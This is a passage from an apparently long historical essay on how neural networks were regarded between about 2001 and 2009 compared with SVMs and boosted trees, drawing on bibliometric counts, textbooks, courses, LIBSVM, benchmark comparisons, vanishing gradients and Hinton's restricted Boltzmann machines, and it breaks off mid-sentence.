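In a much larger count, Cardon and colleagues plotted the influence of two traditions in AI from 1935 to 2005. Their curve has "connectionist" work, meaning neural networks, clearly ahead from the mid-1990s onwards, in years that the pioneers of neural networks remember as a winter. At first sight, this appears to contradict all the evidence so far.

The method, set out in the English version, *Neurons spike back*, explains most of this. In February 2018 Cardon and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, for two sets of terms:

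| Collection | Examples of search terms | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Connectionist | "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "backprop", "deep learning" | 106,278 |
| Symbolic | "expert system", "knowledge representation", "logic programming", "Prolog" | 65,522 |

For each period, they counted the works that each collection cites, adjusted the counts for the total number of publications in the database, and plotted the ratio of the two counts. The curve therefore compares neural networks with symbolic AI, the tradition of programming explicit rules and logical reasoning. Neither set of terms includes SVMs or graphical models, so the curve cannot show how neural networks compared with the methods that displaced them at NIPS.

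The curve also reflects hindsight, because a 2017 deep learning paper that cites LeCun's work from 1998 raises the connectionists' score for 1998. A count made in 2008 would have been lower for networks, though nobody can say by how much. The curve does support the claim that symbolic AI had lost its old lead. By 2008, the view that expert systems were the main alternative to neural networks was about fifteen years out of date.

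The search also reached far beyond the machine learning conferences, since Web of Science covers engineering and the natural sciences too. Researchers in many of those fields use artificial neural networks to fit curves to measurements. There is a trace of this in the study by Schaefermeier and colleagues, where one of the 22 topics is the control of machines. Its ten most typical words include "nn", "adaptive", "nonlinear", "feedback" and "robot". A controller has to predict how a motor or a robot arm will respond, and engineers could train a small network to do that where they had no good equations.

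Neural network researchers also kept their own conferences and journals. When Schaefermeier and colleagues mapped venues by similarity of topic, the specialist neural network venues formed a cluster apart from general machine learning. NIPS now sits in the general group, though nearer to the specialists than any other member. The journal *Neural Processing Letters* started with a mix of topics similar to that of NIPS and ended up with more on neural networks than NIPS had. Over the corpus's five decades, the two neural network topics each account for about 6 to 7% of the papers, compared with an average of about 4.5% across all 22 topics. Neural networks were therefore among the largest subjects in the literature even with the lean years included, partly because they had so many specialist venues.

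*The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (2017) gives a similar impression for a later period. It draws on about 54,000 abstracts from leading journals and conferences between 2007 and 2016, and ranks "support vector machine" first and "neural network" second among its ten topics. SVMs are the only entry that also appears in the data miners' list. But the period includes the first years of the deep learning boom, so the ranking doesn't show how high neural networks would have placed in 2008.

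Neural networks were also used in products, such as LeCun's cheque reader. Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that neural networks still gave the best results in reading documents, citing other groups' work as well as their own record on MNIST. They had in mind uses such as reading faxes, scanned documents and cursive handwriting on Microsoft's Tablet PC. Some speech recognition systems combined a neural network with other statistical models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, which does not appear in the Canadian group's account of its own history, also kept developing neural networks through the decade.

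Most of these users chose neural networks for practical reasons, not because they shared the hopes of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. An engineer who used a small network to steady a robot arm did not need an opinion on whether a network with many layers would one day recognize objects or hold a conversation. Even convolutional networks, the type that worked best on images, were unpopular with engineers, and Simard and colleagues blamed the difficulty of programming them. The widespread use of neural networks is therefore good evidence that they were practical, but it does little to show that anyone outside a few laboratories expected much more from them.

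By 2008, the leading machine learning conferences had largely abandoned neural networks. Data miners paid them little attention, but engineers and the people who built document readers had never given them up. Someone who followed only the most prestigious research would have learned that networks were out of date, and that was an accurate account of the prevailing opinion. Evidence that qualified this opinion was also public, since the 2003 paper that recorded the networks' bad reputation also reported a record result. Yudkowsky's jibe about good marketing is harder to trace to the researchers at NIPS, because the name "neural network" had been bad marketing among them since at least 2000.

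## What textbooks and courses taught, 2001 to 2009

In 2008, an outsider curious about neural networks was more likely to turn to a textbook or lecture course than to the NIPS proceedings. Textbooks lag behind research, often by years, but they show what a careful reader could have learned at the time. None of the books below called neural networks useless.

### Networks as a standard tool

Duda, Hart and Stork treat neural networks favourably in *Pattern Classification* (2001). Their chapter *Multilayer Neural Networks* fills more than 50 pages in draft, and much of it is practical advice on how to scale the inputs, how many hidden units to use and when to stop training. They credit backpropagation with "manifest success on many real-world problems" and call it a mainstay of pattern recognition.

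They also argue for learning features rather than fixing them in advance. Using all polynomials would create too many parameters for a limited training set, and they write that in the preceding chapters they had found "no principled or automatic method for finding the nonlinearities". The objection to polynomials applies less to SVMs, because of their margin. But the case for learned features was in a standard textbook by 2001, well before the results of 2012.

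In the same chapter, Duda, Hart and Stork explain that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, given enough hidden units. They put little emphasis on this result, which a designer can't use to work out how many units a problem needs or to find the weights. They warn that a network with too many weights will do poorly on new data, and that designers who use networks still need to know their data well.

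### Ratings for off-the-shelf use

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by the statisticians Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, came out in 2001 and in a second edition in 2009. In the chapter *Boosting and Additive Trees*, they define an off-the-shelf method as one that a user can apply directly, without much preparation of the data or careful tuning. They then rate five types of method on nine characteristics. These are their ratings for three of them:

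| Characteristic | Neural networks | SVMs | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles mixed types of data | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Handles missing values | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Robust to outliers in the inputs | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Unaffected by rescaling an input, for example with logarithms | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Copes with large numbers of examples | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Copes with irrelevant inputs | Poor | Poor | Good |
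| Extracts linear combinations of features | Good | Good | Poor |
| Interpretable | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Predictive power | Good | Good | Poor |

Neural networks and SVMs have the same rating in every row of this table. Both predict well and are awkward to use. A reader of the table would not have concluded that SVMs had made networks obsolete.

Hastie and colleagues write that decision trees come closest to an ideal off-the-shelf method, except that they are inaccurate. Boosting largely corrects this by training many trees in turn, with more weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. Hastie and colleagues quote Breiman, who in 1996 called boosted trees the "best off-the-shelf classifier in the world". This ranking is not neutral, because Friedman, one of Hastie's coauthors, had worked on the theory of boosting.

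The criteria also suit work with commercial databases, which mix numbers with categories, have gaps and contain many irrelevant columns. Images don't have these problems in the same form, since every input is a pixel and none is missing. Hastie and colleagues similarly write that networks can be quite useful for pure prediction, as in pattern recognition, but are far less useful in data mining, where people want to understand the result. They add that networks had seen limited use in medicine because they were hard to interpret. This complaint resembles the later safety objection, but in the table it counts equally against SVMs.

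### "Quite an art"

The same book has a chapter of just under 30 pages on neural networks. Hastie and colleagues call training them "quite an art" and describe the optimization as nonconvex and unstable unless the user follows certain guidelines. Their main instructions are:

- Put all inputs on the same scale, and start from small random weights. If every weight starts at exactly zero, training never moves, and large starting weights often lead to poor solutions.
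- Use too many hidden units rather than too few, typically between 5 and 100, and add a penalty on large weights (called "weight decay") to prevent overfitting.
- Train from several random starting points, then keep the best network or, better, average the predictions of all of them.

An experiment with artificial data shows why the starting points matter. The rule to be learned was the sum of two S-shaped units plus noise, so a network with two hidden units could match it exactly. Even so, with 100 training examples, two of the ten random starts did no better than a linear fit. Networks with more hidden units soon overfitted when the penalty on large weights was slight, but with a stronger penalty, networks of every size up to ten hidden units did well.

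In a second test, the rule was a product of ten bell curves, one for each input. The networks did worse than always predicting the average, and adding hidden units made them even worse. The problem is hard for a network because the rule has no preferred direction, and 100 examples are very few in ten dimensions.

Hastie and colleagues also retell an experiment from 1989 in which LeCun trained five networks on 320 handwritten digits and tested them on 160 others:

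| Network | Adjustable weights | Correct on new digits |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| One hidden layer, with each unit connected to the whole image | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Two hidden layers, with each unit connected to a small patch | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| The same, with shared weights in the first hidden layer | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| The same, with shared weights in both hidden layers | 1,060 | 98.4% |

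All five networks had more weights than training examples, and all five fitted the training digits perfectly. The big differences on new digits therefore came from the networks' design. With only 160 test digits, the step from 87.0% to 88.5% amounts to about two digits, but the gains from sharing weights are too large to dismiss as a difference of a few digits. Hastie and colleagues write that such networks were better at reading zip codes than any other method of the early 1990s. They attribute the best design to "many person years of experimentation" and conclude that networks are not the automatic tool that people sometimes advertise.

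A method can be a poor choice off the shelf and still produce the best result. Newcomers can use an off-the-shelf rating to decide what to try in the first week, but it doesn't measure what an expert can achieve after years of work.

Parts of the chapter were out of date by 2009. For MNIST, the standard test set of 70,000 digits, Hastie and colleagues list the best error rates "as of this writing", but all come from a 1998 paper. The best network had an error of 0.7% and the best SVM 0.8%, which they rightly treat as a tie. They omit the record that Simard and colleagues set with a neural network in 2003. For further reading they recommend books from 1991, 1995 and 1996. The second edition does cover restricted Boltzmann machines, the two-layer networks that Hinton's group had used since 2006 to prepare deeper networks for training, but it does so in the chapter on graphical models, so someone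 who read only the chapter on neural networks would have missed them.

### The NIPS 2003 challenge

The second edition also reports a success for neural networks that does not fit the story of their decline. In 2003 a NIPS workshop held a competition with five classification problems, including drug discovery, text classification and digit recognition. The training sets had between 100 and 6,000 examples, with between 500 and 100,000 features each. The organizers added fake features that carried no information, so that contestants had to find the useful ones. Seventy-five groups took part, and 16 submitted final predictions.

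Radford Neal, whose work on infinitely wide networks had led others to Gaussian processes, entered the competition with Jianguo Zhang. They were the clear overall winners, placing first on three of the five problems and fifth and seventh on the other two. Their entries combined several methods, most notably a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of 20 and 8 units. A sampling procedure draws a few hundred plausible sets of weights, and the program averages their predictions to approximate the Bayesian average over all possible weights.

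Hastie and colleagues wanted to know why this had worked, so they compared it with four other methods on the same problems. Two of the four applied bagging or boosting to neural networks. Bagging trains many copies of a model on random variations of the data and averages them. Another of the four, random forests, averages many randomized decision trees.

| Method | Average rank on the five problems | Average training time |
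|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural networks | 1.5 | 384 minutes |
| Random forests | 2.7 | 1.9 minutes |
| Boosted trees | 3.4 | 3.0 minutes |
| Bagged neural networks | 3.6 | 3.5 minutes |
| Boosted neural networks | 3.8 | 9.4 minutes |

The bagged networks had the same layers as the Bayesian ones but did much worse, so the architecture alone cannot explain why the Bayesian networks won. Hastie and colleagues mostly credit an efficient way of finding many good networks and averaging them. They also think neural networks suited these problems, though they admit that the strong results of random forests conflict with this explanation. On most of the problems, several methods performed too similarly to separate statistically. The comparison did not include an SVM.

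The result bears on the 1992 variance argument, according to which a flexible network trained on a few hundred examples should overfit badly. Neal and Zhang discarded features only to save computing time, because averaging already prevented overfitting. Their result at the field's own conference showed that neural networks could win on small data sets when used with a theoretically well-grounded method. But the method took about 200 times as long as random forests, and its success with small networks was not evidence that networks with many layers would one day handle vision or speech.

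### SVMs as the default

The clearest endorsement of SVMs comes from the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, dated 2010. In the chapter *Learning from Examples*, they call the SVM "currently the most popular approach" to off-the-shelf supervised learning and recommend that people without specialized knowledge of a problem try it first. They cite its wide margin, its use of a kernel, and that a trained SVM usually needs to keep only a small fraction of its training examples.

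Russell and Norvig's advice, like the ratings by Hastie and colleagues, is for people who know little about the problem. LeCun knew a good deal about images and had built that knowledge into his network. Russell and Norvig also described SVMs as popular, without claiming that they were the most accurate method or that networks had reached their limit.

An information retrieval textbook is more reserved about SVMs. Its chapter *Support vector machines and machine learning on documents* (2009) lists neural networks among the "state-of-the-art classifiers", along with SVMs, boosted trees and random forests. According to the chapter, SVMs are "not necessarily better" than the others, except perhaps when there is little training data.

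The chapter also describes a weakness of SVMs that became important later. In practice, the time to train a conventional linear SVM grows roughly as the number of examples to the power 1.7, so ten times as many examples take about 50 times as long. With a nonlinear kernel, the power is roughly 2.7, and the same increase takes about 500 times as long. For a neural network, Hastie and colleagues say the computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, if the number of passes through the data stays the same. A network can also learn from one example at a time, so it can handle very large training sets. This seems inconsistent with their table, where they rate networks and SVMs as equally poor at coping with many examples.

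A reader in 2009 could have combined these facts and concluded that very large data sets would favour networks over kernels. The importance of this is clear only in hindsight, because faster algorithms for linear SVMs had already appeared and few people had labelled data sets large enough for the difference to matter.

### What students heard

Andrew Ng's machine learning course at Stanford, CS229, reached far beyond the university because Stanford put the lectures online. An archived copy of one transcript, *MachineLearning Lecture11*, shows that the lectures were public by March 2010. The description on Stanford's course page lists neural networks and SVMs side by side, but the course covers SVMs in three of its 20 lectures and neural networks in only part of one. That lecture also covers a spam-filtering method and introduces SVMs. Of the 13 sets of lecture notes, one is about SVMs and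 none is about neural networks.

Ng introduced that lecture by calling neural networks "a brief digression" on which he would not spend much time (Stanford, *MachineLearning Lecture06*). He then described SVMs as the method many people considered the most effective off the shelf, but added that this view "is debatable", according to the subtitles on Amara. He goes slightly further in his written notes, *Support Vector Machines*, where he ranks SVMs among the best off-the-shelf methods and adds that many believe they are the best.

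McCormick (2013) summarized Ng's reasons in notes on the recorded lecture. Ng did not use neural networks, there seemed to be some consensus that SVMs were better off the shelf, and networks were hard to optimize because training could get stuck in one of many local minima. This fairly described the prevailing view, though experience since 1986 had given little support to the worry about local minima. Duda, Hart and Stork had devoted a subsection to how important multiple minima are.

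Ng's course also used a neural network as an early example of success, before students heard neural networks described as a digression. The second lecture presented ALVINN, a system from around 1990 that steered a vehicle with a small neural network, as an application of supervised learning.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, took Princeton's artificial intelligence course, COS 402, in the autumn of 2008, when he was a graduate student in computer science. From the textbook and a lecture near the end of the semester, he got "the distinct impression" that neural networks "had become a backwater". He wrote this long afterwards, in an article about how wrong that impression turned out to be, so the contrast may have sharpened in his memory. Still, his account agrees with the small place that networks had in Ng's course, and his impression was the same view that Yudkowsky held at about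 that time.

### What an outsider could fairly conclude

Someone who had read these books by 2008 would have known that neural networks predicted well, took skill to train and were hard to interpret. They would also have had good reasons to start with an SVM or boosted trees. The courses conveyed a lower opinion of networks than the books did, mostly by spending little time on them. A student who heard one lecture on networks and three on a rival method could infer that the rival mattered more, even if the lecturer called the point debatable.

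The textbooks also lend some support to Yudkowsky's jibe about marketing. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie and colleagues complain of "a great deal of hype" that made networks seem "magical and mysterious", and insist that they are "just nonlinear statistical models". The second edition appeared after Yudkowsky's posts, but much of its chapter on networks is clearly older. Duda, Hart and Stork also say there is nothing particularly magical about networks. So it was respectable among statisticians to complain about how neural networks were sold, even though the name was no longer a selling point at NIPS.

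These authors, however, were arguing against exaggeration, and in the same chapters they taught readers how to use networks well. The chapters covered classification and prediction, and they neither made nor tested the claim that neural networks would not lead to general intelligence.

### How the same authors told it later

Cook quotes a passage from *Computer Age Statistical Inference* (2016) in which Hastie and Bradley Efron describe the "knee-jerk response" of statisticians to neural networks as "What's the big deal?" Those statisticians saw a network as just another nonlinear model, which is almost exactly what Hastie and his co-authors had written in their own textbook. Efron and Hastie now credited computer scientists with "liberated thinking" and with solving problems on a scale far beyond what statisticians were used to. They wrote that inventions of the mid-1990s had made networks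 passé, and that networks came back "with a vengeance after 2010".

Hastie and Tibshirani also co-wrote *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, which gained a chapter on deep learning in its 2021 edition. According to the slides for that chapter, neural networks took "a back seat" when SVMs, random forests and boosting arrived in the 1990s, but were "very dominant and successful" by the 2020s because of faster computers, larger training sets and better software. This is a reasonable account of what researchers paid attention to, but it makes the defeat of the 1990s sound more decisive than it looked in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, where SVMs and networks had identical ratings and tied on handwritten digits.

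Some of the old caution remains in the slides. On 25,000 film reviews, a simple linear method predicts whether a review is positive as well as a neural network does. The example network for MNIST has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, far more than the 5 to 100 Hastie and colleagues called typical in 2009. It has 235,146 weights and learns from 60,000 images. With a penalty on large weights, which the 2009 edition had already recommended, it misreads 2.3% of new digits.

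## Ready-made SVM software and the reputation of network training as a black art

The textbooks' advice to newcomers to start with an SVM was easy to follow by 2005, because a free program called LIBSVM, by Chih-Chung Chang and Chih-Jen Lin of National Taiwan University, automated most of the work. In *LIBSVM*, an early web page for the program, Chang and Lin complained that most SVM software at the time was either complicated or unsuitable for large problems. They wanted people from other fields to be able to use SVMs as a tool.

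### The LIBSVM recipe

Hsu, Chang and Lin, in *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*, grant that people consider SVMs easier to use than neural networks, but warn that beginners often get poor results. Many beginners tried a few kernels and settings at random. Hsu and colleagues recommend this procedure instead:

1. Scale every feature to the range from −1 to 1, or from 0 to 1, and scale the test data in the same way.
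2. Choose the Gaussian kernel, K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which treats two examples as similar if they lie close together. The constant γ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance.
3. Try many pairs of C and γ, and keep the pair that does best in cross-validation. This means splitting the training examples into, say, five parts, training on four of them, testing on the fifth, and repeating until every part has served as the test.
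4. Train on the whole training set with the chosen pair.

Their sample grid has 11 values of C, from 2⁻⁵ to 2¹⁵, and 10 values of γ, from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2³. Testing all 110 pairs with the data split into five parts takes 550 training runs. Hsu and colleagues admit that the search "seems stupid", but with only two settings a cleverer method would save little time, and several computers can share the runs. The values also need not be exact. On one set of credit data, a second, finer grid raised accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.6%.

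They tested the recipe on three problems from users who had written to them for help. The figures show the percentage of correct answers:

| Data set | Training examples | User's own attempt | Raw data, default settings | Scaled data, default settings | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 3,089 | 75.2% | 66.9% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| Bioinformatics | 391 | 36% | 56.5% | 78.5% | 85.2% |
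| Vehicle | 1,243 | 4.9% | 2.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

On the physics data, scaling accounted for nearly all of the improvement. LIBSVM's default γ is 1 divided by the number of features, or 1/4 here. If two examples differ by 10 in a single feature, their similarity is e⁻²⁵, or about one hundred-billionth, and the SVM treats them as unrelated. On the vehicle data, scaling helped little, and the search produced most of the improvement. That test set had only 41 examples, but the jump from one correct answer to 36 is too large to be luck.

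So SVMs could be very sensitive to their settings. In slides for a talk, Lin reproduces an exchange with a developer in a bioinformatics laboratory who had scaled the data and still got only 36% accuracy. Lin asked for the data and reached 83.9%. The advantage of SVMs was that a program could do what Lin did. LIBSVM came with a script that Chang and Lin offer to "users who know NOTHING about SVM". After a single command, it scaled the data, searched the grid of settings and trained the classifier.

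### The same task with a neural network

Suppose that the physicist with 3,089 examples had wanted a neural network instead. *Training Techniques and Tips*, a set of slides from a Harvey Mudd College course in autumn 2008, gives a good idea of the standard advice. Scaling comes first here too. In fact, Hsu and colleagues send their readers to a list of frequently asked questions about neural networks, by Warren Sarle, for the reasons why it matters. After that, the user has more to decide:

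- **Size:** Two or three layers are enough for most problems. To find the number of hidden units, start with a few and double them until the error is acceptable, or start with many and remove the weights that hardly matter.
- **Starting weights:** Draw them at random with a standard deviation of 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs to the unit. With four features, that is 0.5.
- **Learning rate:** Ideally, each weight has its own. A separate rate for each layer is a workable substitute.
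- **When to stop:** Hold back a third or a sixth of the training examples, measure the error on them every few passes through the data, and stop when it starts to rise.
- **Restarts:** Train several times from different starting weights and keep the best network.

This need not take more computing than the SVM. Four sizes, three learning rates and five restarts make 60 runs, or 300 with five-part cross-validation. But when the error stops falling, the user has to work out whether the cause is a local minimum, a poor learning rate, units stuck where their slope is almost zero, or a bug in the program. Bugs are hard to notice because, as Simard and colleagues point out, a network with a bug sometimes gives reasonable results. They checked their own program by changing inputs and weights very slightly and comparing the effect with the derivatives from backpropagation.

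Much of the knowledge needed to train networks also circulated by word of mouth. Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues wrote in *Efficient Backprop* (1998) that tricks "rarely exposed in serious technical publications" could prevent many failures of backpropagation. Their paper came out of a 1996 workshop on such tricks and appeared in a book about them. The Harvey Mudd slides list that book as a reference, so some of the tricks had reached college students by 2008.

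### Why deep networks stalled

For networks with many layers, good habits were often not enough. The usual S-shaped function f, the logistic sigmoid, has its greatest slope, 1/4, at z = 0. On its way back through eight hidden layers, the error signal along any one path picks up the factor

w₁·f′(z₁) × w₂·f′(z₂) × … × w₈·f′(z₈)

The product of the eight slopes is at most (1/4)⁸ = 1/65,536, or about 0.000015. If the weights are around 1, the layers near the input barely change while those near the output learn at a normal pace. Hochreiter (1998), in *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient*, notes that a higher learning rate does not help, because it speeds up all layers equally.

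Larger weights can offset the loss only to a limited extent. A weight of 4 cancels a slope of 1/4, but it also enlarges z, which makes the slope smaller. For a unit with a single input of 1 and no constant b, z equals w, and the factor w·f′(w) peaks at 0.22 when the weight is about 1.5. It falls to 0.07 at a weight of 4 and to 0.0005 at 10. A suitable constant b can bring z back to zero for some inputs, but others will then land where the curve is flat. Hochreiter shows more generally that the factor goes to zero as the weight grows without limit.

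A real layer has many units, so the signal travels along many paths at once, and their contributions add up. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, calculated the effect at the start of training. The customary starting weights lay between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer, and so had a variance of 1/(3n). With n paths, each layer multiplies the variance of the error signal by n × 1/(3n) = 1/3, even if all the slopes are 1. Over eight layers, the typical signal shrinks by a factor of 81. Logistic units, whose slopes are at most 1/4, raise that factor to about five million.

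Glorot and Bengio proposed starting weights with a variance of 2 divided by the total number of units in the two layers they connect. If all layers have n units, the variance is 1/n, and the signal keeps its size as long as the activation function's slope is close to 1. The Harvey Mudd slides had recommended the same variance in 2008, and had also recommended tanh, which has a slope of 1 at zero, over the logistic sigmoid. The slides therefore included an important part of the solution, as one tip among dozens, before anyone had published this analysis of why it mattered.

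Glorot and Bengio then trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. One task was to name the one or two shapes in a small image, with nine possible answers and an unlimited supply of new images. Another was MNIST. The table gives the error rates:

| Hidden units | Starting weights | Shapes | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Customary | 82.6% | 2.2% |
| tanh | Customary | 27.2% | 1.8% |
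| tanh | New | 15.6% | 1.6% |

The logistic network learned almost nothing on the shapes. Its top hidden layer soon gave outputs near zero, where the logistic curve is flat, and it never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suspect that the top layer's outputs are useless at first, so training pushes them towards zero. This does no harm to tanh units, whose curve is steepest at zero. The same logistic network did tolerably well on MNIST, so the field's most popular test would hardly have revealed the problem.

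Nobody had these results in 2005 or 2008, but Hochreiter's explanation had been in print since 1998. He studied recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back into themselves, so that ten time steps act like ten layers. In one test, the network had to retain the first symbol of a sequence until the end. A conventional gradient method failed in every trial with a gap of 10 steps. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber with units that preserve the error signal, succeeded in every trial with a gap of 100. Specialists therefore had an explanation of the problem, and a solution for one kind of network, ten years before Yudkowsky's posts.

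### A record without "arcane black magic"

Simard and colleagues blamed the slowdown in neural network research partly on a belief that training needs "arcane black magic" to get the best results. In their 2003 paper, they tried to refute this belief on MNIST.

Simard and colleagues' convolutional network takes a 29-by-29-pixel image. Its first layer has five grids of 13 by 13 units, and its second has 50 grids of 5 by 5. Each unit takes input from 5-by-5 patches in the layer below, and all units in a grid share the same weights. The next layer has 100 ordinary hidden units, and the output layer has ten units, one for each digit. The researchers started with small random weights and a learning rate of 0.005, which they multiplied by 0.3 after every 100 passes through the data. They left out several popular refinements, including weight decay and separate learning rates, because trial runs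 had shown no benefit.

They put more effort into the training data. To make new examples, they shifted every pixel of a digit by a random amount, smoothed the shifts so that neighbouring pixels moved together, and scaled them up. These "elastic" distortions imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. Simpler "affine" distortions only move, rotate, stretch or slant the whole digit. These are some of the error rates that Simard and colleagues list, including earlier results by others:

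| Method | Distortions | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | Affine | 1.4% |
| Virtual SVM | Affine | 0.6% |
| LeCun's convolutional network of 1998 | Affine | 0.8% |
| Network with one ordinary hidden layer | None | 1.6% |
| The same | Affine | 1.1% |
| The same | Elastic | 0.7% |
| Simple convolutional network | Affine | 0.6% |
| The same | Elastic | 0.4% |

To make a virtual SVM, the user retrains an SVM on altered copies of the examples that define its boundary. With affine distortions, it ties with the simple convolutional network. The record of 0.4% depended on elastic distortions, which nobody in this comparison had tried with an SVM, so the table does not prove that networks beat SVMs when both have the same data. But networks were better suited to training on many distorted copies, since a kernel SVM's training time grows much faster than the number of examples.

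Simard and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on 50,000 digits without distortions. It had 800 hidden units and more than 600,000 weights, and its error was 1.6%. The Harvey Mudd slides include a rule from 1989 that a network needs at least 20 training examples per weight to get its error down to 5%. This network would have needed over 12 million digits under that rule, so a student who followed the rule would never have tried a network of this size.

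Simard and colleagues still needed some expert judgment. They had to find the right strength and smoothness for the distortions, and they tried several numbers of grids before settling on 5 and 50. They also knew what handwriting looks like. But anyone could copy the settings from the paper. The team suspected that some of the old tricks had been ways to cope with slow computers, since computers had become about 30 times faster in the eight years since similar experiments.

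### Comparisons across many data sets

Recognizing handwritten digits favors people who know how to build knowledge of images into a network. For most other data, a newcomer would want to know how a plain network compares with other methods. Rich Caruana of Cornell University studied this for years. In the summary of his talk *Which Supervised Learning Method Works Best for What?*, he asks whether SVMs had replaced neural networks and reports that no method was best at everything.

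*An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) compared ten methods, including SVMs, neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. It used 11 data sets, with 5,000 training examples each, and scored the results on eight measures. Boosted trees did best and random forests came second, ahead of neural networks and SVMs. The data sets were fairly simple, with about 50 features on average and at most 200.

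Some of the measures concerned probabilities. If a method gives many patients a 70% chance of having a disease, about 70% of them should have it. An SVM gives only a score, which the user has to convert into a probability. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) had found that neural networks give reliable probabilities without correction, but that boosted trees, random forests and SVMs give the best ones after correction.

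Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina (2008), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions*, criticized the 2006 study for using so few examples and features. They chose 11 new problems with between 761 and 685,569 features and up to 120,000 training examples. They divided each method's result by the median of all ten methods, so that 1 means typical, and averaged over three measures:

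| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random forests | 1.010 |
| Neural networks | 1.004 |
| Boosted trees | 1.003 |
| SVMs | 1.003 |

When Caruana and colleagues repeated the ranking on 20,000 random resamples of the 11 problems, random forests came first 73% of the time, and the other three were in effect tied for second. Neural networks were consistently good but never outstanding, and on accuracy alone they placed fifth.

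The networks achieved this with very little tuning. Caruana and colleagues tried nine combinations of hidden-layer size (8, 16 or 32 units) and learning rate, compared with about 145 combinations of kernel and C for SVMs. The networks had one hidden layer and learned by ordinary gradient descent with early stopping. The group wrote the network program for the study with help from students on a Cornell course. The usual programs for kernel SVMs could not handle some of the data sets, so the group switched to an approximate method and gave it 30 minutes per setting.

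### How far networks deserved the reputation

Training deep networks deserved its reputation as a black art. A beginner who tried to train a network with eight layers in 2005 would probably have seen the training stall without knowing why. Layer-by-layer pre-training offered a way around this from 2006, but it was also a specialist's technique.

The reputation was overstated for networks with one hidden layer, the kind that most textbooks described and most engineers used. Nine settings were enough for these networks to match carefully tuned SVMs, so training them did not require black magic. An outsider could have known this by the summer of 2008, when Caruana and colleagues presented their results at a leading machine learning conference.

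Some of the gap in convenience came from software. A program could just as well scale the data for a small network, try a grid of sizes and learning rates, and keep the best result. LIBSVM, a well-known free program, did the equivalent for SVMs and had a guide for beginners, while the usual advice on networks left these choices to the user. A good program mattered a lot, since LIBSVM users had been getting 36% and 5% accuracy on problems where the guide's recipe reached over 85%. Convolutional networks were less convenient still, because people who wanted one generally had to program it themselves.

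Better starting weights and a different kind of unit later removed most of the difficulty with depth. The rectifier, max(0, z), has a slope of 1 whenever its input is positive, so the signal can pass through eight active units without the slopes shrinking it. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot and colleagues (2011) found that deep networks of these units could reach their best results without pre-training when they had large labelled data sets. Software libraries that compute the backward pass automatically later removed most of the programming work, but users still choose learning rates largely by trial.

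## The first results of the revival, 2006 to early 2009

In the mid-2000s, Hinton's group found a way to train networks with many layers even though the error signal fades on its way back from the output. The method trains each layer separately, mostly without labels, before training the whole network. Hinton (2005) previewed the result, and *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) gave the details.

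### The restricted Boltzmann machine

Each layer starts out as part of a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). This is a small network with visible units, which hold the pixels of an image, and hidden units, which come to represent features. Every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Each visible unit has a connection to each hidden unit, but units of the same kind have no connections among themselves, hence "restricted". An RBM assigns an energy to every combination of pixels v and features h:

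E(v, h) = −Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between pixel i and feature j, and b and c are constants for the individual units. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^−E, so low energy means high probability. A positive weight lowers the energy when its pixel and feature are both on.

Since the hidden units have no connections among themselves, a program can work out each one separately from the image:

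P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = cⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ

Suppose a feature has c = −3 and a weight of 2 from each of two pixels. It turns on with probability 73% if both pixels are on, 27% if only one is, and 5% if neither is. A formula of the same form gives the probability that each pixel is on, given the features.

Training should make real images more probable. To do this exactly, one has to compare how often a pixel and a feature are on together in real images with how often they are on together in images that the RBM generates itself. Generating fair samples takes a long time, because the program has to go back and forth between pixels and features until the results settle down. Contrastive divergence, a shortcut that Hinton published in 2002, can stop after a single round trip:

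1. Show the RBM a real image and turn its hidden units on or off at random, using the probabilities above.
2. Reconstruct the pixels from the hidden units.
3. Compute the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction).

The angle brackets stand for averages over a batch of images, and ε is the learning rate. If a pixel and a feature are both on in 40% of the real images but only 30% of the reconstructions, the weight between them rises by 0.1ε. The procedure needs no labels and sends no error signal through other layers.

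### Stacking and fine-tuning

To build a deep network, Hinton and colleagues trained one RBM on the images and froze its weights. They then trained a second RBM on the activities that the images produced in the first RBM's 500 hidden units. They trained a third RBM, with 2,000 hidden units, on the output of the second and ten units for the digit labels. The complete network had about 1.7 million weights.

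They also gave a mathematical reason to expect further layers to help. For any probabilities Q that the network might assign to the features of an image v,

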